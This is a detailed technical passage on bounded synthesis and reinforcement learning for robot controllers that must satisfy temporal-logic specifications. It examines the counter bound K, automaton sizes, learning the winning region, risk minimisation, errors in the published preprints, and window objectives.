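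The table also shows why listing the permitted actions in each state requires a bound. Without one, the robot can wait once and still satisfy GF r, but waiting every time violates it. No list of permitted actions in C and R can express this. With the counter, the list can permit waiting at counter 1 and forbid it at counter 2. Filiot and colleagues call the list of all safe moves in every position of a safety game its master plan. It covers every winning strategy, and they note that Büchi games have nothing comparable.

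### What K means

For GF r, the path may contain at most K steps in a row without r, so two successive visits are at most K + 1 transitions apart. The K-step limit also applies before the first visit.

For FG p, which requires p to hold forever from some step on, K instead limits the total number of steps without p on the whole infinite path. This is because the natural automaton, which has two states and moves to the rejecting one whenever p is false, has only one run, and the count never resets. Suppose a robot must eventually settle in its charging bay, and K = 20. If the bay is 21 steps away, the robot exceeds this limit before it arrives, even if it then stays there forever.

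The meaning of K can also change with the automaton. For GF r, one could replace q₁ with two states, only one rejecting, and let runs alternate between them while r is absent. Without a bound, this automaton accepts the same sequences. But each run now visits a rejecting state only every second step, so K = 2 permits gaps of four steps instead of two. A designer who leaves the translation to a software tool therefore has to inspect the automaton to know what K requires.

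In Oura and Ushio's example, the robot must visit a blue area and a green area infinitely often and never enter the red one. With K = 20, it may go at most 20 consecutive steps without visiting blue and at most 20 without visiting green. Oura and Ushio describe this more loosely as repeatedly visiting the two areas within 20 time steps.

The term "time steps" could also mislead, because K counts transitions and Oura and Ushio's model has random dwell times. Two visits to the blue area may be 21 transitions apart. If each transition takes 2 minutes on average, the gap between visits averages 42 minutes and has no upper limit. If the dwell times are exponential and independent, the gap exceeds an hour in about 3.5% of cases. Dwell times do not affect the counters, so a robot can satisfy the bounded objective surely and still return arbitrarily late. In their method, only the risk objective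 discourages long dwell times.

### What the bounded objective guarantees

A run that visits rejecting states at most K times visits them finitely often, so every sequence that satisfies the bounded objective also satisfies the original specification. A sequence that satisfies the bounded objective for one K also satisfies it for every larger K. For example, the automaton for GF r accepts only sequences in which r holds at every step when K = 0, and accepts all sequences in which r fails for at most two steps in a row when K = 2.

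The same holds for probabilities. A policy that satisfies the bounded objective with probability 0.9 satisfies the original specification with probability at least 0.9. A low probability for the bounded objective doesn't imply a low probability for the original specification, because the policy may satisfy the specification in a way that violates the bound K.

No value of K recovers GF r completely. The robot that visits the checkpoint at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on leaves gaps of 8, 89 and 899 steps, and these gaps eventually exceed any bound. Schewe and Finkbeiner point out that even all the bounded versions together generally accept less than the original automaton, but that the difference concerns only systems with infinitely many states. A controller with finitely many states that satisfies the specification also satisfies the bounded version for every sufficiently large K.

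### Why some finite K is enough for sure satisfaction

Suppose a policy with finite memory satisfies the specification surely in a finite decision process. We can combine the process, the policy's memory and the universal co-Büchi automaton into one finite graph, with an arrow for every possible move. This graph has no reachable cycle through a rejecting state. If it had one, there would be a possible path on which some run goes round the cycle forever and visits the rejecting state infinitely often, and that path would violate the specification.

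If no cycle in the graph contains a rejecting point, a run can pass through each rejecting point at most once, so the number of these points limits the number of rejecting visits. If the process and the memory together have m states and the automaton has f rejecting states, a bound of K = m·f is enough. Schewe and Finkbeiner used this link between the size of the controller and the number of visits.

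With the reliable door, the policy that waits once, goes to the checkpoint and returns has a cycle of three states (the first corridor step, the second corridor step and the checkpoint). The automaton has one rejecting state, so K = 3 is certainly enough. K = 2 is also enough, because no run is in the rejecting state when the robot is at the checkpoint.

The argument depends on the word "surely", which means on every path, not only with probability one. With the unreliable door, failed attempts create a cycle through the rejecting state. The robot leaves this cycle with probability one, but not on every path. For the bounded objective, Oura and colleagues prove that a policy satisfies it with probability one only if it satisfies it on every path. Any path that enters the unsafe state does so after finitely many steps, and every finite sequence of possible steps has positive probability, so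 a policy that allowed such a path would violate the objective with positive probability.

To find a K that works for every controller, one needs to know how large the smallest correct controller can be. Filiot and colleagues show that for a specification automaton with n states, if a correct controller exists at all, there is one with at most n^(2n+2) + 1 states. This gives a sufficient bound of

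K = 2n (n^(2n+2) + 1)

For n = 3 this is 39,372, and for n = 5 it is about 2.4 billion. Since n can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, K can grow doubly exponentially. Schewe and Finkbeiner give a similar value, m·n^(2n+2)·|I|, where m is the number of rejecting states and |I| is the number of possible inputs. Both proofs use the kind of determinisation that the algorithms avoid.

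In practice, synthesis tools start with much smaller numbers than these. Filiot and colleagues try K = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stop as soon as the controller can win. In parallel, they run the same search for the environment with the negated formula, because if no controller can satisfy the specification, the first search would otherwise continue up to the theoretical limit. In all their experiments, a K below 3 was enough to determine whether a controller could satisfy the specification.

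This experience doesn't carry over directly to robots. In reactive synthesis, the specification contains everything that the controller may assume about its environment, so a bound can depend on n alone. No bound computed from the formula alone can cover every decision process. If the checkpoint is 50,000 steps away, for example, the robot needs a K of almost 50,000, even though the automaton for GF r stays the same size. For GF r, however, the number of states in the process provides a simple bound. If the robot can satisfy GF r surely, it can do so with a positional policy. Under that policy, it never returns to the same state between two visits to the checkpoint, because it could then repeat that loop forever. The values in the learning experiments are also larger than those in the synthesis benchmarks. Oura and colleagues used K = 10 for two robots in seven rooms, and Oura and Ushio used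 K = 20 on a grid of 25 cells.

### How large the automaton becomes

For GF r, the deterministic automaton has K + 2 states: one with the counter cleared, one for each value from 1 to K, and the unsafe state. With several recurring goals, the numbers of possible counter values, including cleared, multiply. Oura and Ushio's automaton with K = 20 has 443 states. Its counters for the blue and green areas can each be cleared or have any value from 1 to 20, which gives 21² = 441 combinations, and the unsafe state brings the total to 442. Oura and Ushio do not break the number down, so the purpose of the last state is unclear.

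Oura and colleagues estimate worst-case growth at a factor of about K^m, where m is the number of rejecting states. The definition allows more growth than this, because runs can carry their counts into non-rejecting states.

For the same specification without a bound, a deterministic Büchi automaton needs four states:

- one for waiting for blue;
- one for waiting for green after blue;
- an accepting state for having just completed both;
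- a trap for having entered the red area.

On the grid, the product has at most 100 states with this automaton and up to 11,075 with the other.

Oura and Ushio's own example counts against one of the reasons given for using bounded synthesis, that it produces smaller automata. Oura and colleagues write that these automata are generally smaller than the corresponding Rabin automata, and that their method therefore tends to produce smaller state spaces than earlier learning methods. In the example, a Rabin automaton with four states is enough, since a deterministic Büchi automaton is a Rabin automaton with a single pair whose first set is empty. Oura and Ushio's automaton is more than a hundred times as large. Neither paper reports the size of a Rabin automaton.

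The claim makes more sense as a statement about worst cases. If the universal automaton has n states, each counter in a safe state has one of K + 2 values, so there are at most (K + 2)^n combinations. The determinisation result that Schewe and Finkbeiner cite gives up to n^(2n+2) states. For n = 10 and K = 3, that is about 10 million compared with 10²², and the counter bound remains smaller for K up to about 156. For complicated formulas and a small K, bounded synthesis can therefore need far fewer states.

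Worst-case sizes are a poor guide to simple patrol tasks. The universal automaton for the blue and green example needs about four states. With K = 20, the worst-case limits are 234,256 states for the counters and 1,048,576 for determinisation, but the actual automata have 443 and 4 states respectively. Adding a third area to visit widens the gap, as the Büchi automaton grows to five states and the counter automaton to more than 21³ = 9,261.

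A better construction for this objective could not shrink the 443 states by much, because an automaton that enforces two separate deadlines must track how long ago the robot visited each area, and any two of the 441 combinations can lead to different verdicts later. But the designer can choose a different bounded objective for the same formula. She can start from the four-state Büchi automaton and use a single counter for the steps since the robot last completed a round of blue and then green. With K = 20 this takes 42 states: 20 for each of the two waiting states, one for a completed round and one unsafe state. K then limits the length of a round instead of the gap between visits to each area. Neither version is stricter, since each permits some paths that the other forbids.

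The number of states also mattered less for the programs that bounded synthesis was made for. Filiot and colleagues use the fact that if the controller can win with a given set of counters, it can also win when any of them is lower, so their algorithm stores only the highest winning combinations. They also split a long conjunction into its parts, compute the master plan of each part and solve the combined game using only the moves that these plans permit, which lets them handle formulas several pages long. The learning methods use neither technique. Their Q-table has separate entries for every combination of counters, so learning about one combination doesn't directly update the estimates for the others.

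## Learning the winning region and minimising risk inside it

Because the agent does not know the transition probabilities, it must learn by trial which states and actions keep it out of the unsafe state. Oura and Ushio divide the work into three phases. In phase 1, the agent finds the winning region, learns a policy for reaching it from outside, and collects data on transitions and dwell times. In phase 2, it uses these data to compute the policy with the lowest long-term risk inside the region. In phase 3, it combines the two policies.

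Most of phase 1 comes from earlier work by Oura and colleagues. Before the 2022 letter, Oura and Ushio's technical report on a surveillance robot, *線形時相論理仕様を満たす監視ロボットの最適経路の有界設計法に基づく強化学習* (2021), added a risk computed from the cost of each transition.

### Reward and discount

The agent receives a reward of 0 for every transition into a safe state. For every transition into the unsafe state, it receives the negative reward

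(1 − γ_acc) · r_n

In both the letter and the earlier study, r_n = −1 and γ_acc = 0.9, so this reward is −0.1. The discount factor depends on the state: it is γ_acc in the unsafe state and γ = 0.9999 everywhere else. Since the agent can never leave the unsafe state, its total from the moment of entry is

−0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = −1

A single penalty of −1 that ends the episode would have the same effect. The value of a policy from a safe state s is then

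V(s) = −P(violation) × E[ γ^(N−1) | violation ]

where N is the number of steps until the agent enters the unsafe state. If the policy can never lead there, the value is 0. If it can, the value is below 0. This holds for every γ between 0 and 1, so the agent can identify the winning region without a discount factor close to one.

Outside the region, γ matters more, because a late violation counts for less than an early one. Suppose one action leads to the unsafe state immediately with probability 0.5, while another leads there ten steps later with probability 0.6. With γ = 0.9, their values are −0.5 and about −0.21, so the agent would choose the second action, even though it is more likely to violate the objective. With γ = 0.9999, the values are −0.5 and −0.5994, so the agent would choose the first. Its choice changes at γ ≈ 0.982.

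Oura and colleagues prove that such a threshold below one always exists. The product has finitely many positional policies, so there is a smallest gap in value between the best policies and the rest. When γ is close enough to one, discounting changes the values by less than this gap. In a three-state example with γ = 0.9999, they calculate values of −0.49995 and −0.74992 for choices with violation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.75. But the threshold depends on probabilities that the agent does not know, and Kazemi and colleagues raise this objection against discounting in general.

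### Removing actions that can leave the region

At the start, the agent sets all Q-table entries to 0 in safe states and to −1 in the unsafe state. The pairs of a state and an action whose entry is 0 are the surviving pairs, and the states with at least one surviving action form the estimated region. The agent then repeats these steps:

1. Start in a state of the estimated region.
2. Take a surviving action and record the next state and the dwell time.
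3. If the next state is in the estimated region, continue from there with step 2.
4. Otherwise, update the entry for the last state and action, which makes it negative and removes the pair. Then start a new episode.

For the patrol robot with the reliable door and K = 2, the learner needs to remove only one pair. Waiting twice in a row takes the robot into the unsafe state, so with α = 0.1, the entry for waiting at counter 2 becomes 0.1 × (−0.1 − 0.9) = −0.1. The remaining pairs are exactly the winning ones.

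With the unreliable door, the removals spread backwards:

| Removed pair | Observation that removes it | New entry |
|---|---|---|
| C, counter 2: wait | the robot enters the unsafe state | −0.1 |
| C, counter 2: go | the attempt fails and the robot enters the unsafe state | −0.1 |
| C, counter 1: wait | the robot moves to counter 2, now outside the region | −0.01 |
| C, counter 1: go | the attempt fails and the robot moves to counter 2 | −0.01 |
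| R: return | the robot moves to counter 1, now outside the region | −0.001 |

No pair survives, so with K = 2 this door leaves no winning region at all.

A removed pair never comes back, because no reward or entry is ever positive and an update therefore cannot bring a negative entry back to zero. The agent also never removes a winning pair. It removes a pair only after observing a transition to the unsafe state or to a state where it has already removed every action, and no policy can satisfy the bounded objective with probability one after such a transition. The estimated region therefore always contains the true one and shrinks towards it. If the agent stops too early, the region is too large, and some of the remaining actions can still lead to a violation.

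Only the sign of an entry matters in this part of the procedure, so the agent could store a single bit for each pair. A bit would also be more reliable. In the table above, each step backwards multiplies the entry by about 0.1, and the agent never updates it again in phase 1 because it no longer takes that action. After about 320 steps backwards, the entry would round to zero in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and the program would treat a removed pair as a surviving one. This could happen with the unreliable door and K = 400.

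### How the agent explores

Oura and colleagues choose uniformly among the surviving actions and start more episodes in states that the agent has rarely visited. Oura and Ushio instead start each new episode at the boundary of the estimated region, in a state where a surviving action can lead out of it. At the boundary, the agent prefers actions with a high estimated probability of leaving the region. Elsewhere, it prefers actions whose transition and dwell-time estimates are most uncertain, as measured by entropy.

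This makes sense for learning, because the agent can remove a pair only by leaving the region. But it also makes the robot seek out violations during training. The method aims at a safe final policy and offers no protection while the robot learns. Oura and colleagues leave combining it with safe learning methods to future work. Starting an episode in a chosen state also requires a simulator, or someone to put the robot in the right place. The counters are easy to set because they are only numbers in a program.

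The definition of the boundary has a flaw. It includes a state if a surviving action has a positive probability of leading out of the region, but the agent doesn't know the true probabilities. The winning region of a safety condition depends only on which transitions are possible, so an agent that knew them could calculate the region by removing pairs until nothing changed, without trial and error. An implementation has to replace the true probabilities with estimates.

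The agent could also learn much more from each transition. When the robot moves from one cell to another, the automaton's rules determine what would have happened with any other counter values. One observation could therefore update the entries for all 443 automaton states in the grid example, but the algorithm as printed updates only one.

### Estimating transitions and dwell times

Phase 2 is model-based because it requires estimates of the transition probabilities and the dwell-time distributions. Oura and Ushio use Bayesian inference, in which the agent starts with a prior distribution over the unknown parameters and updates it with the recorded data. Their experiment uses a Dirichlet prior for the transition probabilities and a Gamma prior for the rate of each exponential dwell time.

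For the door, the simplest Dirichlet prior amounts to counting one success and one failure in advance. If 7 of 10 attempts succeed, the estimate of p is (7 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 0.67. This estimate depends only on the robot's position and action, so all automaton states share it. When the agent removes a pair, it discards that pair's data, which is wasteful because the same transitions would still help estimate p for the same position and action at a lower counter.

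The estimated dwell-time distribution averages over all the rates that are plausible given the data, so it has a heavier tail than an exponential distribution. With a Gamma prior of shape 1 and ten observations, the standard deviation is about 11% larger than the mean, whereas the two are equal for an exponential distribution. The risk factor is therefore somewhat too high for transitions with few observations, which makes the policy slightly cautious about them. With only one observation, the standard deviation is infinite, so an implementation needs either a stronger prior or more data for every surviving pair.

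### Reaching the region from outside

A robot outside the winning region can at best maximise its probability of reaching the region. Oura and colleagues prove that, for an optimal policy, this probability equals the satisfaction probability. With probability one, the robot eventually enters either the region or the unsafe state, because any set of states in which it could stay safely forever would itself belong to the region.

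The agent learns this part of the policy with ordinary Q-learning. An episode ends when the robot enters the region, where the value is 0. The learning rate α has to decrease slowly enough that its sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of its squares is finite. Setting α to 1/i at the i-th update meets both conditions. For the removal of pairs, α stays constant instead.

The same argument suggests how to avoid the unknown threshold for γ. Under every positional policy, a robot outside the region eventually enters either the region or the unsafe state with probability one. The agent could therefore use γ = 1 and a single penalty of −1 when a run ends in the unsafe state. The value of each policy would then be exactly minus its probability of violation, so the timing of a violation would no longer affect which policy the agent chooses.

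### Minimising risk among the surviving actions

Every winning action leads only to states in the winning region, and each of these states has at least one winning action. The robot therefore stays safe on every path as long as it takes a winning action at each step, even if it chooses among them at random or chooses differently each time it visits a state.

Oura and colleagues prove this property for supervisors. A supervisor blocks some of a system's possible events and permits the others, so it may leave several options open. They show that a supervisor satisfies the bounded objective with probability one exactly when every controller that uses only one of its permitted options at a time does too. Both must also allow for events that nobody can block. Their supervisor permits every surviving option inside the region, and no other supervisor that is certain to be safe can reach more states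 from there. Outside the region, it permits only the best option, because in their model an additional option can change the probabilities of the other events.

Oura and Ushio use the same freedom to reduce risk. Since any combination of winning actions satisfies the bounded objective, the agent can choose among them by risk alone. This would not work with the original objective GF r, because a robot choosing by risk alone could wait forever.

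In phase 2, the agent computes the long-term risk of each surviving pair from the equation for V* given earlier. It uses its estimates of T and Risk, and in each next state s′ it takes the minimum over the surviving actions only. Value iteration starts with all values at zero and repeatedly applies the equation to every surviving pair. With γ_r = 0.9, each pass reduces the largest remaining error by at least 10%, so 44 passes bring it below 1% of its initial size. This step requires no further interaction with the environment.

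For the patrol robot with the reliable door and K = 2, the exact values are:

| State | Surviving action | Long-term risk |
|---|---|---|
| C, counter 1 | wait | 36.9 |
| C, counter 1 | go | 39.9 |
| C, counter 2 | go | 39.9 |
| R | return | 43.2 |

Each value assumes that the robot takes the best surviving actions afterwards. The robot should wait once, go to the checkpoint, return and wait again. This policy has a long-term risk of 36.9, compared with 52.6 for going to the checkpoint at every opportunity.

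Phase 3 requires no further learning. The robot follows the policy from phase 1 until it enters the region, then follows the risk policy. If the estimated region is correct, the robot never leaves it.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

Oura and Ushio prove that the learned policy converges in probability to an optimal one as the amount of data goes to infinity. The theorem needs the following conditions:

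- The discount factor γ is above the unknown threshold.
- The agent observes every state of the final estimated region infinitely often.
- The learning rates follow the two rules above.
- The true transition and dwell-time distributions belong to the families that the designer has chosen, and these families meet some technical conditions.

Removing pairs requires the agent to observe every state and to try every surviving action repeatedly, since it could otherwise overlook an exit. The uniform choice of actions used by Oura and colleagues meets this requirement. The exploration rules in the letter only specify which actions the agent should prefer, so an implementation should give every surviving action a positive probability.

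The condition on the distributions causes no problem for the transitions, because the model in the experiment can represent any probabilities over a finite set of next states. It does restrict the dwell times. In the museum example with λ = 1, the room with rare long delays has a true risk factor of 24.6, and the room that always takes 10 minutes has one of 10. An agent that models both dwell times as exponential can learn only their means, 5 and 10, and it doubles them to get risk factors of about 10 and 20. It therefore prefers the room with rare long delays, and more data will not correct this. A designer who wants to limit variability needs a family of distributions in which the mean and the standard deviation can vary separately.

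The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it doesn't bound the number of episodes needed for a given accuracy. Oura and colleagues also leave this question for future work. The agent can't tell from its table that the region is final, because a dangerous transition that has never occurred looks the same as an impossible one.

### The grid experiment

Oura and Ushio test their method on a simulated robot in the 5 × 5 grid, with K = 20. They measure progress in phase 1 by dividing the number of truly winning pairs by the number of surviving pairs, a ratio that reaches 1 when the two sets are equal. Averaged over 50 repetitions, the ratio settled after about 9,000 episodes.

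Each episode ends when the robot leaves the estimated region, and the agent removes only one pair per episode. The agent therefore had to remove at most 9,000 pairs in the 9,000 episodes, but the episode count is little guide to how many steps the robot took. The ratio is also a lenient measure of safety, because it can be close to 1 even if the robot reaches an unsafe pair in every round. For example, if there are 10,000 winning pairs and one unsafe pair remains, the ratio is 0.9999, which looks the same as 1 in a plot.

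The agent then learned the policy outside the winning region in another 5,000 episodes. This policy leads the robot to cell (3, 4), where it enters the region.

The evidence on risk is much weaker. It is one sample path, on which the robot tends to stay near the centre of the grid, where dwell times are meant to be short. Oura and Ushio conclude that the robot minimises the long-term risk, but they give no value for it and no path of a robot that ignores risk. Such a robot might also spend much of its time near the centre while travelling between the blue and green areas. They could easily have compared the robot's long-term risk with the lowest possible value, which they could have calculated from the same simulated model that gave them the true winning pairs for the ratio.

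### The two-robot experiment

Oura and colleagues report more detailed results, though without a risk objective. Two robots move through seven rooms. Each must return to its own recharging room infinitely often, and they must never be in the same room at the same time. Some moves are random. In one room, for example, an event the supervisor cannot block may send the second robot to any of three other rooms, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The bound is K = 10, and the other parameters are the same as on the grid.

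The experiment consisted of 100 learning sessions, each with 4,000 episodes for finding the region and 200,000 for learning how to reach it. Each episode could last up to 5,000 steps. In the first part, the average reward rose to 0 and the average time before leaving the estimated region reached the full 5,000 steps by about episode 2,500. The learned supervisor also came to permit the same options inside the region as the optimal supervisor.

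The results outside the region were less complete. Only nine reachable states lie between the winning region and the unsafe state. At the end of each session, Oura and colleagues counted in how many of them the learned supervisor agreed with an optimal one:

| States in agreement | Sessions |
|---|---|
| 9 of 9 | 52 |
| 8 of 9 | 38 |
| 7 of 9 | 10 |

After 200,000 episodes, 48 of the 100 sessions still had a wrong choice in at least one of nine states. The results don't show how much these errors lowered the probability of satisfying the specification, and the reduction may be small if the wrong option was almost as good as the right one.

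This part takes longer. Inside the region, the agent can rule out an action after a single bad transition. Outside, every action may lead to a violation, so the agent has to compare probabilities. Estimating a probability near 0.5 with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 2,500 independent trials, and two good options may differ by less than 0.01.

Neither experiment compares the procedure with another learning method. The experiments show that the procedure can find the winning region in small examples, but not that it does so faster than a method based on Büchi or Rabin automata.

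### What to correct before implementing the method

The preprint of the letter contains several errors that would affect an implementation. Oura and Ushio published the journal version in *IEEE Control Systems Letters* in 2022. It may correct some of these errors, so an implementer should compare the two versions.

| Part of the method | Preprint | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the red area | ¬G c | G ¬c |
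| Choosing an action in phase 2 | arg max of the long-term risk | arg min |
| Minimum in the risk formula | over the surviving actions of the current state s | over those of the next state s′ |
| Both Q-learning updates | no discount factor | multiply the value of the next state by its discount factor |
| Rate of the exponential dwell times | formula can give zero or negative values | use a positive rate that decreases towards the walls |

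The arg max is the most harmful of these errors because the program would still run and the robot would still be safe. The robot would, however, take the riskiest surviving action in each state. The patrol robot would go to the checkpoint at every opportunity, and its long-term risk would be 52.6 instead of 36.9.

The wrong action set can also go unnoticed. Waiting at counter 1 leads to counter 2, where the printed formula would take the minimum over waiting and going. But waiting does not survive at counter 2 and has no defined long-term risk there. If the program stores a zero for it, waiting at counter 1 appears to have a long-term risk of only 1.

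The missing discount factor does little harm as long as the entries for the unsafe state stay fixed at −1. If the program also updates these entries, they fall without limit.

The preprint by Oura and colleagues has a related error. Its equations for the optimal values use the discount factor of the state the agent leaves, while its algorithms correctly use the factor of the state it enters. With the wrong factor, the penalty for entering the unsafe state would be about 1.1 instead of 1. The journal version, published in *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control* in 2024, is the better starting point for implementing the supervisor.

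## Choosing the bound and recognising when none works

Oura and colleagues call K a design parameter and describe choosing it as a trade-off, because a larger K makes the bounded objective less conservative but the automaton larger. K also affects how much risk the robot takes and how often it does its job, and for some processes no value of K works.

### How K affects the risk

With the reliable door, a step at the checkpoint has a risk of 10 and a step in the corridor has a risk of 1. The least risky policy therefore postpones each visit for as long as the counter allows. It spends K steps in the corridor and one at the checkpoint, then starts again, so its average risk per step is

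(K + 10) / (K + 1)

The long-term risk with γ_r = 0.9 also has a simple formula. The K corridor steps of a round contribute 10(1 − 0.9^K) and the checkpoint step contributes 10 × 0.9^K, so a round adds exactly 10, discounted to its start. A new round starts every K + 1 steps, so the long-term risk from the start is

10 / (1 − 0.9^(K+1))

The last column of this table uses the dwell times suggested earlier, half a minute per corridor step and five minutes at the checkpoint.

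| K | Average risk per step | Long-term risk | Average time per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 52.6 | 5.5 minutes |
| 2 | 4 | 36.9 | 6 minutes |
| 9 | 1.9 | 15.35 | 9.5 minutes |
| 20 | 1.43 | 11.23 | 15 minutes |
| 50 | 1.18 | 10.05 | 30 minutes |
| 99 | 1.09 | 10.00 | 54.5 minutes |

K is meant as an upper limit on the gap between visits, but minimising the risk makes the actual gap equal to K. If a designer chooses K = 99 instead of 20 to be generous, the robot visits the checkpoint about once an hour instead of four times.

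The long-term risk keeps falling as K grows, so it doesn't help in choosing K. Beyond K = 50 it hardly changes, although the robot's visits become much rarer. The risk approaches 10, its value when the robot waits forever, but never reaches it, so there is no least risky policy that satisfies GF r without a bound.

All this depends on the specification and the risk being in conflict. If the checkpoint had a risk of 0.5 instead of 10, the least risky policy would go there at every opportunity, and any K from 1 upwards would give the same behaviour.

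### A door that sometimes fails

With the unreliable door, each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2. A robot that always tries will eventually get through with probability one, both the first time and after every return to the corridor. It therefore satisfies GF r almost surely.

The bounded objective gives a very different result. The robot exceeds the bound if it fails K times in a row, which happens in each round with probability 2^(−K). The probability of getting through n rounds without a violation is

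(1 − 2^(−K))^n

For every K, this goes to zero as n grows. Waiting doesn't help, because it uses up steps in which the robot could have tried the door. The best satisfaction probability is therefore 0 for the bounded objective, whatever the value of K, and 1 for GF r.

A probability of zero on an infinite path may still mean very little over the working life of a robot:

| K | Violation within 1,000 rounds | Average time until a violation |
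|---|---|---|
| 5 | almost certain | 3 hours |
| 10 | 62% | 4 days |
| 15 | 3% | 4.5 months |
| 20 | 0.1% | 12 years |

Here a round takes about six minutes, because the robot needs two attempts on average and then spends five minutes at the checkpoint. With K = 20, most operators would be happy with this robot, even though it has the same satisfaction probability as a robot that never tries the door.

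### What a discount factor of 0.9999 does to the estimate

A learning agent may not notice that the satisfaction probability is zero. In the reward scheme described earlier, the value of a policy should be close to minus its probability of violation. For the robot that always tries the unreliable door, the value from the start is approximately

−1 / (1 + 3(1 − γ)2^K)

The 3 is the average number of steps in a round. With γ = 0.9999, the value used in both experiments, this gives −0.77 for K = 10 and −0.003 for K = 20. Anyone who reads −0.003 as a probability would conclude that the robot fails in 0.3% of cases, but it is certain to fail eventually.

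In their proof about the threshold for γ, Oura and colleagues show that, with a penalty of −1, the value differs from the negative of the violation probability by at most 1 − γ^N, where N is the longest expected time to a violation from any state. With K = 20, N is about 3.1 million steps, so at γ = 0.9999 this limit is practically 1 and excludes nothing. The designer would need a γ within about 3 × 10⁻⁹ of 1 to bring the value below −0.99.

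The search for the winning region avoids this problem because it uses only the signs of the entries. With K = 20, the agent removes all 41 pairs in 41 episodes, just as it removed all five with K = 2. The search is quick if training can start at high counter values, where one failed attempt exceeds the bound.

If the region is empty, the designer knows that no policy satisfies the bounded objective with probability one, but the agent has no region in which to minimise the risk. Every policy achieves the maximum satisfaction probability of 0, so every policy is optimal by Oura and Ushio's definition, including one that waits forever.

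In practice, discounting means the robot learns to try the door at every step until the first violation, because this postpones the penalty. After the violation, the product stays in the unsafe state, where all actions have the same value, so the robot has no incentive to keep trying. If the implementer resets the counters after each violation, the robot keeps trying and satisfies GF r almost surely, although it sometimes exceeds the bound.

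### What happens as K grows

Some processes behave like the reliable door, some like the unreliable one, and others fall in between. A general rule follows from two results by Oura and colleagues discussed earlier. Under the bound, satisfaction with probability one means sure satisfaction, and the best satisfaction probability equals the best probability of reaching the winning region.

Let P_K be the highest probability of satisfying the objective with bound K. A product state is "sure" if some policy satisfies the original specification on every path from that state, and P_sure is the highest probability of reaching a sure state. As K grows, P_K never decreases, and it converges to P_sure.

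P_K cannot exceed P_sure for any value of K. From any state in the winning region, some policy satisfies the bounded objective surely, and therefore the original specification. Every state in the region is therefore sure, so the probability of reaching the region is at most P_sure.

P_K also comes as close to P_sure as we like when K is large enough. Suppose a policy reaches a sure state with probability P_sure. For any ε > 0, there is a number n such that the policy reaches a sure state within n steps with probability at least P_sure − ε. A run that does so makes at most n + 1 rejecting visits by then, counting the initial state. From the sure state, a finite-memory policy can satisfy the specification surely, and as shown earlier, such a policy allows at most some fixed number k of further rejecting visits. With K = n + 1 + k, the satisfaction probability is therefore at least P_sure −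 ε.

Whether a larger K can help therefore depends on the role that chance plays. Delays due to chance do no lasting harm if they occur only on the way to a sure state. If they can recur forever, they eventually exceed every bound. Three variations on the door show the difference:

- The lock jams like that of the unreliable door, but it stays open after the first success.
- A lift first takes the robot to one of two floors. With probability 0.7 it finds the reliable door there, and with probability 0.3 the unreliable one.
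- The robot has the unreliable door, but it can also take a detour that leads from the corridor to the checkpoint in exactly 30 steps.

| Process | P_K for K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 | Limit | Best probability for GF r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable door | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lock that stays open | 0.969 | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 1 | 1 |
| Lift | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Detour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1, from K = 30 | 1 |
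| Unreliable door | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The detour and the unreliable door look identical up to K = 29, so getting the same result over a range of bounds doesn't prove that every larger K will fail too. At K = 30, the robot can satisfy the bounded objective by taking the detour every time. At K = 35, it can try the door five times before taking the detour.

For GF r, the search for K can stop at the number of states in the process, because a K of that size is enough in every sure state. If the winning region is still empty at that value, it is empty for every K.

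### Window objectives

Researchers in formal verification have studied similar limits as "finitary" and "window" objectives. In *Life is Random, Time is Not*, Brihaye, Delgrange and colleagues (2019) slide a window of at most λ steps along the path and require good behaviour inside every window. For GF r, the path must reach r within the window from every position, so a window of length λ corresponds to K = λ − 1. They solve this much as bounded synthesis does, by adding the state of the current window to the process and forbidding windows that stay open too long. They also prove that any policy that satisfies this condition almost surely also satisfies it surely.

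One of their examples has the same structure as the unreliable door. From state s₁ the process moves to s₂, where at each step it stays or moves on to s₃ with equal probability. From s₃ it returns to s₁. With probability one, the process visits s₃ infinitely often, but for every window length, the wait between visits also exceeds that length infinitely often. Each round has the same positive probability of such a long wait, independently of the others, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma infinitely many rounds will have one.

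Brihaye and colleagues show that two relaxed versions of the bounded objective still have probability zero in their example. One ignores finitely many violations and requires the limit only from some point on. The other lets each path have its own limit. Fixing the limit or leaving it open, and forbidding violations at the start or ignoring them, gives four combinations, which *Expected Window Mean-Payoff* (2018) also applies to average payoffs.

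The relaxed versions do help with the lock that stays open, which corresponds to another example by Brihaye and colleagues:

| Requirement | Lock that stays open | Unreliable door |
|---|---|---|
| At most K steps without a visit, from the start | 1 − 2^(−K) | 0 |
| The same, but only from some point on | 1 | 0 |
| Each path has some finite limit | 1 | 0 |
| GF r | 1 | 1 |

(The entries are the best satisfaction probabilities for K ≥ 1.) A designer whose robot has trouble only at the beginning could therefore use the second requirement and ignore early violations. But that requirement is no longer a safety condition, so she would lose the list of permitted actions that Oura and Ushio use to minimise risk.

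Brihaye and colleagues also prove a result close to the limit derived above. An end component is a set of states in which a policy can stay forever and move from any state to any other. With probability one, a path eventually stays in one. Inside an end component, the best probability of satisfying a window objective that ignores early violations is either 0 or 1. It is 1 only if part of the component allows the policy to respect the limit surely. Values in between arise because chance affects which component the path ends up in, as in the lift example.

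Windows and K are not always equivalent, because a window counts steps whereas K counts visits to rejecting states. The three-state example shows this if we replace its specification with the parity objective that Brihaye and colleagues use. A parity objective gives every state a number and requires the smallest number that occurs infinitely often to be even. Here s₁, s₂ and s₃ have the numbers 1, 2 and 0. Every path satisfies the objective, even one that stays in s₂ forever, yet every window version has probability zero. A co-Büchi automaton for this objective can count the visits to s₁ since the last visit to s₃. This count never exceeds one, so K = 1 is enough on every path. Bounded synthesis may therefore still work when every window fails.

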